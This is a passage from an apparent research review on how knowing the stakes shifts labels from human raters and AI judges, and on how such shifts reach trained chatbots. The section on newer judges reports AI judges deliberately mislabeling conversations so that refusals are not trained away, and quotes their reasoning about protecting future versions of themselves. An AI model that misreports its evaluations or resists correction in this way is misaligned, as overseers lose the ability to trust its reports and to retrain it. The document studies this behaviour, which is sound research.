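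Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had read the rule. Classifiers trained on the factual answers wrongly flagged more items as violations. Using those answers reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary data, because the researchers chose items that arguably had at least one of the features.

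The experiment varied the question people were asked but kept the stakes the same. The researchers aimed to pay both groups at least $12 an hour, the rules were fictional, and the answers affected no real dogs. The experiment therefore can't show whether people judge differently when something depends on their answer. It does show that a company can't safely treat answers to one question as answers to another. A company that asks raters whether the direct ibuprofen reply leaves out a serious warning, and counts every yes as a breach of its safety policy, will probably get a more cautious chatbot than one that asks whether the reply breaks the policy.

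A test of the effect of stakes must therefore keep the question the same. Coyne's two wordings do not, because whether a system should be able to produce an output is a different question from whether the output is offensive.

Stakes may still be part of the explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that wrongly reporting a violation might harm somebody, whereas getting a fact wrong only misdescribes the world. Under the formula for jurors, someone who thinks a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad should report a violation when it seems more than 50% likely. Someone who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad should wait until it seems 67% likely. If a dog had a 60% chance of counting as large, that person would call it "large" on the factual question but allow it under the rule. The researchers didn't test this, though they could have by telling some workers that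 a real owner would have to move.

To test whether a little context was enough, a third group answered the factual questions after reading, for example, that the aim was to find dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The context made no clear difference for dogs or meals, and for all four kinds of item the results still differed from the verdicts of people who had read the rule. One sentence about purpose may therefore change labels much less than asking for the verdict itself, although these sentences didn't mention anyone who would be affected.

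### Paying for accuracy

Neither of these experiments paid people more for being right. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) did so in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, where 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers looked for 20 spelling errors in an article. Some workers earned a flat 50 cents. Others could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that other workers had found, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than the first group. But workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more.

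The researchers also promised some workers the basic fee if they found just one error. When there was no bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer errors than those who got no such promise. On Mechanical Turk, customers can reject bad work, in which case the worker loses the fee and her approval rating falls. Ho, Suri and colleagues suggest that workers therefore treat even a flat fee as payment for performance, and that a higher fee gives them more to lose.

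If this is right, a rater on a flat fee already has something at stake, and comparing flat fees with bonuses understates how much pay affects her work. The result also offers another explanation for what happened when workers marked cells that nobody would keep. They were promised payment too, and that alone might have made them less careful, whatever they thought the work was for.

Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pictures, but not read handwriting or transcribe short recordings of strong accents. People already read 95.2% of the handwriting correctly without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the words in the recordings right, but a bonus doesn't help someone who can't make out a word. People who spent longer on the spelling and picture tasks did better, while time made no clear difference in the other two. Camerer and Hogarth found the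 same pattern in laboratories. Ho, Suri and colleagues recommend running a small trial at a flat fee before offering bonuses, to see whether people who take longer do better work.

Many labellers now check an AI's suggestions instead of starting from nothing. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bonuses affect this kind of work, using 2,784 people in the United States. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each shown with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and said whether the figure was correct. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Half the participants could earn £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

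This is weak evidence against bonuses in general. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence on average, about 4% of the fee, and many people may have thought they had no chance. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best at a difficult task. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules.

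A small amount of extra work had a clearer effect than the bonus. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Rejecting a suggestion took more effort than accepting it, which pushed people towards accepting. If a company makes raters write an explanation only when they call a reply unsafe, it should expect them to call fewer replies unsafe.

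### Bonuses when there is no right answer

Spelling errors and emissions figures have correct answers, so a company can tell who has earned a bonus. Preferences are harder to check, because a rater who disagrees with everyone else may be careless or may just have different values. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes hiding a few easy pairs among the ordinary ones and paying a bonus to raters who get them right. It selects the easy pairs by finding those on which an existing reward model is most certain.

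In one experiment, 90 people each judged which of two replies was safer, nine times. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the basic fee by getting two check questions right. For 45 people, the check questions included instructions on which reply to select, while for the other 45 they looked like ordinary questions. People who passed the hidden checks got 92.2% of the remaining questions right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

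Hidden checks therefore seem somewhat better at identifying careful raters, although the groups were small. The experiment can't show whether the bonus changed anyone's labels, because no group went without it. Passing the checks shows only that a rater can correctly label pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. If a company used the same method on the ibuprofen pair, it would be paying raters to agree with its old reward model.

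*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking raters for self-consistency, which doesn't require a correct answer. For instance, a company could show a rater the same pair of replies twice. Suppose she reaches the same opinion whenever she is careful and picks at random otherwise. She will then give the same answer on 68% of repeated pairs if she is careful 60% of the time, and on about 90% if she is careful 90% of the time. She gains nothing by guessing what the company prefers. But she could get a perfect score by always choosing the longer reply, and a bonus for consistency might encourage her to do that.

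The paper also compares a bonus for reaching a fixed score with pay that rises steadily with the score. The bonus gives raters a reason to do just enough to pass. If the company checks n labels, its loss, compared with being able to see each rater's effort directly, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with steadily rising pay. Increasing the checks from 25 to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its former size with the bonus, but to 25% with steadily rising pay. These are mathematical results about how fast the loss falls when there are many checks, and they assume that the score measures what the company wants.

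### What labellers learn about the use of their answers

Paid raters often know less about how their labels will be used than about their pay. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a worker who joined the Google contractor GlobalLogic in 2024 and rated replies for projects including the Gemini chatbot. "We had no idea where it was going, how it was being used," she told The Guardian, adding that raters typically get as little information as possible.

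Other raters at least know that a model will learn from their labels. The people who compared replies for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, agreed through the data companies Scale AI and Translated that their data could be used for training. For *PRISM* (2026), researchers told colleagues from a related laboratory that their labels would help calibrate an AI judge. But raters can agree to either use without knowing which products their labels will affect or how much each label will count.

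Raters can also consent without taking the information in. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) recruited people through the freelance site Upwork. Anyone who accepted the job automatically accepted a standard agreement explaining how the organisation might use their data. People can do this without reading the terms, so a company that wants to know whether its raters have training awareness should ask them.

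Some researchers hide the purpose of the labelling. The three students who labelled data for *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) were told that their labels would appear in a research paper, but not what it was about, to reduce bias. This is sensible if the third view is right, because people who know the purpose may label to influence the result, but it is a mistake if the second view is right, because people need to believe that their answers matter. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025, found that authors often leave out how they paid, trained and checked their annotators, so outsiders often can't tell what conditions the annotators worked under.

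Raters can guess the purpose of their work even when no one tells them. Tech Policy Press published an account by a data worker who marked crossings in aerial and satellite photos of a desert without knowing why. After a few sets of photos, the worker began to suspect that someone would use the data to catch people rather than help them, and stopped doing the task. If others did the same, the remaining labels came disproportionately from people who had no such suspicion or didn't mind.

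All of these people were recruited to label. A product user who presses thumbs-down, by contrast, knows which product she is judging, and the purpose is fairly obvious to a member of the public who is invited to help write a chatbot's rules. But neither the button nor the invitation shows how much people's answers will count, or whether the company will use them at all.

### Looking for a direct test

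The most useful experiment would randomly vary what preference raters learn about deployment and keep everything else the same. A search for work since June 2024 on arXiv, a server where many AI researchers post their papers, returned eight results, none of which reported such an experiment. One search is weak evidence that nobody has run one, and a company could have tested its own instructions without publishing the results.

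*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for distortions caused by working conditions that change a rater's state, rather than by lasting differences between raters. Learning that a label will affect patients could be one such condition. An audit of existing labels can't easily separate its effect from those of fatigue, pay or new instructions, but an experiment can do so by randomly assigning which raters are told that their labels will affect patients.

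The closest randomised study is *Labor as Capital*, a working paper about employees rather than raters. Some employees watched a video about what AI can do in the workplace, which stressed that companies can train AI on data they collect by monitoring staff. Others watched a similar video that left out the role of workers' data. Comparing two versions of one message would also suit a labelling study, because it avoids the problem in the ultimatum games, where only the training groups saw a webcam. The employees only reported their behaviour and policy preferences, but a study of raters should compare the labels themselves.

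## Whether AI judges also respond to stakes

Researchers can easily test whether stakes affect an AI judge by showing it the same reply twice, once with a sentence about the consequences of its verdict and once without. This experiment seems not to have been run on human raters.

The results matter because AI judges now supply many of the labels developers use to train and test models. Developers also use AI judges to moderate content, decide whether a draft needs more work and settle disagreements between AI agents, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). Some combine human and AI labels, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) finds that simply mixing the two works less well than correcting for the judge's bias. If telling an AI judge about consequences changes its verdicts, a model's safety score will depend partly on what the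 developer told the judge.

### Telling a judge what will happen to the model

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (*Context Over Content*, 2026) gave 1,520 replies to three judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, and a smaller Qwen model that was trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 and writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The replies came from two safety tests, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. Each test contributed equal numbers of clearly safe answers, borderline answers, refusals and openly harmful answers. The borderline answers most resemble the direct ibuprofen reply. For example, one accurately describes which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the safety advice.

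In the baseline condition, the researchers told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. In the other three, they added a short passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT":

- **Retraining:** the verdict was part of a safety monitoring programme, and models with consistently low scores "will undergo mandatory retraining".
- **Decommissioning:** the verdict was part of a critical safety audit, and low-scoring models "will be decommissioned and permanently removed from production deployment".
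- **Deployment:** high-scoring models "will be deployed to millions of users".

Each judge then labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The researchers measured

change in verdicts = % labelled unsafe with the passage − % labelled unsafe without it

so a negative number means that the judge became more lenient. The largest consistent changes were for HarmBench's borderline replies.

| Judge | Unsafe, baseline | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
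|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| Smaller Qwen model with R1-style reasoning | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

In relative terms, the judges flagged 7% to 30% fewer of these replies when they read about consequences.

### How much of the leniency is real

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety tests moved towards leniency, but that count includes comparisons that didn't change. In their full results, 46 comparisons became more lenient, 10 didn't change and 16 became stricter. The results differ greatly between the two tests.

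| Test | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 was lenient fairly consistently. Qwen2.5-72B became stricter in five comparisons there and more lenient in one.

The 72 comparisons are also not fully independent. Each judge saw each reply once per condition, and all three passages share the same baseline. If a judge happened to be strict in its baseline run, it would look more lenient in all three comparisons. The researchers' significance test treats all 72 comparisons as independent, so it overstates how sure we can be.

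AI judges sometimes change their verdicts when they are simply rerun. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models and found that rerunning an unchanged judge altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. Changes are more likely when the models are closely matched. Other researchers found that up to 6.8% of safety verdicts changed on a rerun. At that rate, about ten verdicts would change in a set of 150 replies. If the directions of the changes are random, they will typically move the share labelled unsafe by about 2 points, and seldom by more than 4. Most of the falls in the borderline table are larger than this, but the average change on WildGuard is well within it.

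On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 flagged fewer flawed answers but more refusals after reading about consequences, so leniency alone doesn't explain these results either. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of refusals unsafe in the baseline and 66% when the passage said low scores would lead to decommissioning. Refusing an ordinary question isn't dangerous, so the judges were probably using "unsafe" to mean "bad". The passages seem to have changed which faults the judges penalised.

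### What the written reasoning shows

Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning model's 4,560 judgments under the three passages for signs that it was considering the consequences, and found none. They conclude that someone checking the reasoning for this bias would miss it.

That is possible, but a count of exactly zero is suspicious. The search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which a judge could easily use when discussing a harmful chemistry answer, regardless of what it had read about retraining. The results also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments, so some of the model's output may be missing. Before relying on the zero, someone should run the same search on the baseline reasoning and read a sample by hand.

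Other research does show that AI judges can leave out what influenced them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented details, such as a date or the author's education, to pairs of replies and asked six judges to choose one and briefly explain why. On factual questions, swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points towards the reply dated 2025, but GPT-4o never mentioned the date in its reasons. Two other judges were influenced about as much as GPT-4o on these questions and mentioned the date about half the time. However, a brief reason leaves out more than a full train of thought would, and a date can be relevant to a scientific answer.

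### Is it the stakes or just the extra words?

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment passage to make judges stricter, since a bad model could reach millions of people. They suggest two reasons it didn't. Any talk of consequences may make a judge avoid conflict, or training on human preferences may have taught models to be lenient when the stakes seem high.

These explanations are compatible, because the first concerns what triggers the leniency and the second where it came from. To test the second, researchers could compare a model before and after preference training, which Gupta and colleagues didn't do. They also didn't consider an alternative to the first explanation, that the judge favours the model it is evaluating. Such a judge should be lenient in all three cases, because a good score spares the model from retraining or removal and earns it a wider release. Managers' ratings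 also rise when a promotion depends on them. A passage in which *high* scores lead to removal would help distinguish this alternative from the first explanation, since a judge that favours the model should then become stricter.

A simpler possibility is that judges react to any change in their instructions. Gupta and colleagues had no condition that added an equally long passage about something unimportant. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, come closer to testing this. Their judges read records of what AI agents had done, along with a written safety policy, and decided whether each agent's behaviour was safe. The researchers then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They rearranged sentences, swapped in synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each new version kept the same rules, exceptions and standard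 of proof. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, the researchers calculated

extra changes = % of verdicts that changed after rewording − % that changed on an identical rerun

They also tried adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee.

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Extra changes, all rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Irrelevant details: changed to unsafe | Irrelevant details: changed to safe |
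|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points | 16 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points | 7 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points | 9 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points | 3 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

Harmless edits can therefore change about as many verdicts as the passages about consequences did. But the irrelevant details mostly made judges stricter, by up to 5.5 points overall, while the passages about consequences made them more lenient on HarmBench. So adding just any text probably doesn't make a judge more lenient. The two experiments used different judges and tasks, though, and a version number is very different from a warning about a critical audit. Something in the passages probably caused the leniency, but it could have been the mention of an audit or the capital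 letters rather than the consequence itself.

In Weng and colleagues' tests, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, whereas no single kind of rewording added more than 10.4 points. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in the rules. Direct instructions about strictness can have large effects in other settings too. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) found that a short instruction to be a strict grader, with no mention of consequences, pushed 14 of 17 models far from the marks that human graders gave, and three stopped grading altogether.

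Larger models may be more consistent. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge that Weng and colleagues tested, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on a rerun. They still call it fragile because 31% of its changes were on clear cases with equivalent policies. But rewording didn't increase the total number of changes, so these may be ordinary inconsistency. Results may also differ between policies. Under a second policy, the figure for GPT-5.4-mini rose from 1.1 to 6.1 points.

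### Newer judges that protect a refusal

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of stakes on newer models, and it uses a better control. The test used 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some of the instructions were to help with an experiment meant to distress AI systems, and the rest were to help run a surveillance system. Judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", since the model had refused.

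In one version, the researchers told the judge that developers would use conversations with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. An accurate label would therefore help to train the refusals away. In a second version, the researchers said the same about the "compliant" label instead. The two versions differed only in the label named, so a general reaction to extra text or to talk of consequences can't explain a difference in the judge's labels between them. A third version mentioned no consequence.

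| Judge | Wrong labels when accuracy would discourage refusals | Wrong labels with no stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

When the consequence was reversed, the error rate fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. Each percentage comes from 90 judgments of the same 18 conversations, so a few unusual conversations could affect it, but they are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

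These results from AI judges are the clearest experimental evidence so far for the third view. The judges often acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning but strategically misreported it, giving the opposite label because of the effect the true one would have. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 wrote, "If I mark this NON_COMPLIANT, it becomes a negative training example". It then treated that one label as enough to push future models towards blind obedience, although a single label would usually have very little influence.

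Ambiguous wording explained some of the errors, since a judge could read "followed its operator's instructions" to include the developer's general rules, which may permit refusals. When the researchers changed the question to rule out that reading, wrong labels fell to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the Claude judges, but most of these judges also refused to give a label much more often. With the original question, an official option to decline also reduced errors, but Sonnet 4.6 still chose the wrong label 26.7% of the time when an accurate label would discourage refusals.

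Judges from four other developers mislabeled 1% to 14% of cases under the original question. This doesn't show that these judges are more honest, because Lynch and colleagues chose conversations about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other models might mislabel conversations that touch on different values.

The judges that Gupta and colleagues tested tended to be lenient on HarmBench whichever consequence they read about, while the Claude judges' errors depended on the consequence, so these results don't replicate that leniency. Unlike those judges, the Claude judges often discussed the consequence openly in their reasoning. A developer may therefore catch some of these distortions by reading a judge's reasoning, but can't assume that it will reveal them all.

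### How far the likeness to people goes

AI judges share some habits with people. An editor's note to Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge* compares an AI grader's generous scores to a polite colleague's feedback in a performance review. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* concludes that an earlier score in the prompt can sway the score a judge gives, much as an irrelevant number swayed the students in Nairobi.

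Such habits could come from the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in models that predict human preferences to patterns in their training labels, and finds that training can magnify small patterns. But those biases concern features such as style and length. Nobody has traced an AI judge's leniency to human raters who were lenient because their labels had consequences.

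AI judges resemble human raters least when the rater's own interests are involved. A human rater may choose the cautious ibuprofen reply to keep her job, but an AI judge has no wages or reputation to protect. The nearest equivalent is an AI judge that treats the next model as itself in its reasoning. In one case, for example, Opus 4.8 objected to "training future versions of me" not to refuse.

It is also unclear whether an AI judge must expect a consequence, as a person must, for that consequence to affect its verdict. The phrase "critical safety audit" might affect a model's verdict just because similar words appeared alongside certain kinds of verdict in its training data.

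The effect can also last longer in people than in AI judges. People who trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept rejecting low offers days after the training had ended. A judge that starts each case with no memory of the last can't carry the effect over, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by not mentioning the consequence. Some of the effect may remain, because a judge can still guess what its labels are for. To test this, Lynch and colleagues also deleted the line that described the judge as part of a training pipeline. Errors fell clearly for only one of four Claude judges.

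When a thousand people label pairs, some of their errors cancel out, but a single AI judge applies the same bias to every pair. Weng and colleagues found that different judges changed their verdicts on mostly different cases, so a panel of several models could reduce the effect of wording, though it wouldn't correct a bias they all share.

Developers can retrain an AI judge in ways they can't retrain a person. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 graded exam answers. Afterwards, telling the models to be harsh barely changed their marks. The same method might make a judge less sensitive to stakes, but only if stakes didn't influence the people who graded the examples.

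## What the findings mean for the validity of alignment data

Suppose 60% of raters choose the cautious ibuprofen reply when they think nothing depends on their choice, and 70% choose it when they know their labels will train a chatbot for patients. Supporters of the first view would expect differences this large to be rare. Supporters of the second would trust the 70%, and supporters of the third would suspect that some raters were trying to steer the chatbot. All three groups face the question of whether a company should train on the judgments raters make when they think nothing depends on them or on those they make knowing the effects.

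Neither labels given with consequences nor labels given without them are better in every case. Courts want jurors who know that the verdict is real, but they exclude anyone who would profit from it. Thinking about the people affected can remind labelers of relevant facts, while a personal stake can lead them to ignore those facts. The choice also depends on what the company wants to learn from a label.

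### Whose judgment the label should record

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and each has different implications for what a company should tell them.

In the first role, extension, raters apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers usually know that their chatbot will reach real patients, so a rater who thinks she is doing an exercise may overlook things they care about. But learning how the designers weigh kidney damage against untreated pain would help her more, because her label is wrong if the stakes make her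 more cautious than the designers are.

In the second role, raters give designers evidence, which may concern a fact, such as whether taking ibuprofen and lisinopril together can strain the kidneys. The answer doesn't depend on who will read it, so knowing the consequences should only make a rater check more carefully. If knowing them makes her mark a true but risky statement as false, the company loses information. It would do better to ask how likely she thinks the statement is to be true, and decide separately how much risk to accept.

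Labels may also be used as evidence of what a community thinks, for example whether most people would find a joke offensive. Reminding raters that their labels will be used for training could make this evidence less valid, because they may start reporting what they want chatbots to say instead of what offends people.

In the third role, raters have authority, so designers follow their decision because of who the raters are, even without proof that it is correct. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature" and requires that they be a random or representative sample of the public and that the company agree to be bound by their decisions. These raters clearly need to know the consequences of their labels, since nobody can responsibly set a policy without knowing that they are setting one. Some of what the third view calls steering is then legitimate. A legislator is supposed to think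 about precedent, so a rater with authority may choose the cautious reply because she wants all medical answers to be more careful.

Few paid raters have that kind of authority. Companies hire them for their skills or availability, may drop them for disagreeing, and can discard their labels. Telling them that they decide how a chatbot treats patients would be misleading. Coyne warns that companies can use such claims to appear to hand over responsibility while keeping control.

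A label that records only "A is better" can mix all these roles. Coyne treats medication dosage as a matter of evidence. Reasonable people disagree about how much directness to give up for safety, and for such questions Coyne recommends extension or authority. A company could therefore ask pharmacists to check the claims in both replies, and ask a representative group of patients how cautious the chatbot should be. Coyne recommends splitting the work this way but leaves open how to combine the results when they conflict.

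Unclear roles also make the effect of stakes harder to predict. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that they could not tell whose standard to apply. If a company told such raters that their labels would affect patients, some might try harder to guess the company's policy, while others might follow their consciences.

AI judges can't represent the public, so the case for telling them about consequences is weaker. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges replies by written principles. Coyne regards this partly as extension, because the designers choose the principles. A variant, Collective Constitutional AI, lets a representative group choose them. With either method, developers can write any concern about consequences into the principles without telling the judge what a particular verdict will lead to.

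### When there may be no opinion to reveal

This discussion assumes that raters have an opinion to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many don't. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. They divide labels into four kinds:

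- **Non-attitudes:** the rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences:** the rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out.
- **Measurement artifacts:** something went wrong, for example because the rater misread the reply.
- **Genuine preferences:** the rater's opinion stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

If they are right, the second view needs changing, because stakes can't reveal an opinion the rater doesn't have. A rater who learns that patients will rely on her label may think harder and form an opinion, but then the stakes helped create it. The stakes may also influence what that opinion is, since a message about patients draws attention to safety.

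Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on two datasets. The first, PRISM (unrelated to the AI-judge project of the same name), contains people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. In 44 of those 136, the question, reply and model were exactly the same. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

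The researchers classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these counts don't show that most labels are non-attitudes. Context could also explain some of the inconsistencies, since a greeting that suits the start of a conversation is useless in the middle. They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool, which probably includes different replies to the same question, and a careful rater should often score those differently.

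The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people imagined that an AI gave a helpful and accurate answer to each of 150 prompts, and rated the harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. People's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not all the choices are convincing. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, only one prompt says that nobody will exploit them.

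The best-known result is that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = spread of a person's ratings within a theme / spread expected in a random set of her ratings

where spread means variance. They then simulated panels of five raters, and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and panels from the less consistent half changed 11. But 17 of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two numbers, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, although a company that filtered its raters would keep only one half.

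A more serious problem is that the measure may count sensible distinctions as inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Their method could turn a request about illegal guns into eleven versions, from the legal steps for buying a gun to a guide to smuggling guns. Someone who rates the first near 0 and the last near 100 may count as inconsistent because her ratings on the theme are widely spread, while someone who rates anything about guns at 90 will look consistent. This could also help explain why the more consistent raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers don't say how many verdicts would change if they split the raters at random, so some of the 17 may be due to chance. The repeated items are better evidence for their argument than the 18.6%.

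Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that raters weren't paying attention. They reply that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed a check, and the rest rated obviously harmful prompts 92 on average and obviously harmless ones 7. But the task typically took 65 minutes, and a rater can pass three checks and still skim a prompt about reactors.

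Another objection is that errors average out over many raters. The researchers reply that less consistent raters were also more lenient, so their errors don't cancel, but this reply relies on the doubtful measure of consistency. They have a stronger answer to the proposal to use a better statistical model of noise. A company should discard a non-attitude but respond to a constructed preference by improving the question, and a single estimate of noise can't show which it has. The two are hard to tell apart, though, and the researchers had to do it by judgment for PRISM.

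They accept that human feedback may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, but they expect people to keep deciding what is acceptable. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how common these problems are or how much they affect finished models.

### How a shift in labels reaches the chatbot

A uniform shift cancels out when raters compare two replies, but it can change whether a single reply is labeled safe. Suppose a company treats any reply that scores below 4 out of 7 as unsafe, and raters who know the stakes score everything one point lower. The cautious reply falls from 5.5 to 4.5 and is still labeled safe, but the direct reply falls from 4.5 to 3.5 and is now labeled unsafe. Some developers train on labels like these. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from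 single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

An uneven shift does affect pairwise labels. If support for the cautious ibuprofen reply rises from 60% to 70%, its reward advantage over the direct reply rises from

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 to ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

where ln is the natural logarithm. How much this changes the chatbot depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the chatbot change more. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the known solution for a chatbot that balances reward and penalty perfectly:

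new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given question and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for the cautious reply by the one for the direct reply cancels Z, which leaves

new odds = starting odds × exp(gap / β)

With β = 1, 60% support for the cautious reply multiplies its odds by 1.5, and 70% support multiplies them by 2.3. With β = 0.1, the multipliers are about 58 and 4,800. The table applies these multipliers to an imaginary chatbot that can give only these two replies.

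| Cautious replies before training | Support in the labels | Cautious replies after training, β = 1 | Cautious replies after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 60% | 14% | 87% |
| 10% | 70% | 21% | 99.8% |

If the chatbot starts with no preference and β is 1, it copies the labels exactly, so a 10-point error in the labels becomes a 10-point error in its behaviour. With β = 0.1, it nearly always gives the cautious reply, with or without the error. The shift still matters to people who need the direct reply, because direct replies fall from about one in 59 to one in 4,800.

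A small β amplifies the effect of stakes most when raters are almost evenly divided. If the share of raters who prefer the cautious reply rises from 48% to 52%, a chatbot that starts with no preference goes from giving that reply 31% of the time to 69%. A company should therefore worry most about stakes on questions that split its raters, who are also least likely to have firm opinions on those questions.

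All these figures are illustrative. Real chatbots have a vast number of possible replies, and developers often stop training before it reaches the perfect balance. The values of β mean little on their own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. But Xiao and colleagues used 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in their experiments, so the values in the table are not extreme.

Their main concern is that standard training also carries over the starting model's habits, as the last two rows show. They propose a different penalty, designed to make the chatbot give each reply as often as the reward model's preferences imply. A version of this method reduced the mismatch between a small Llama 2 model and its reward model by 29%. The method could stop training from exaggerating a shift in the labels, but the chatbot would still learn the shift.

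### What a company could do

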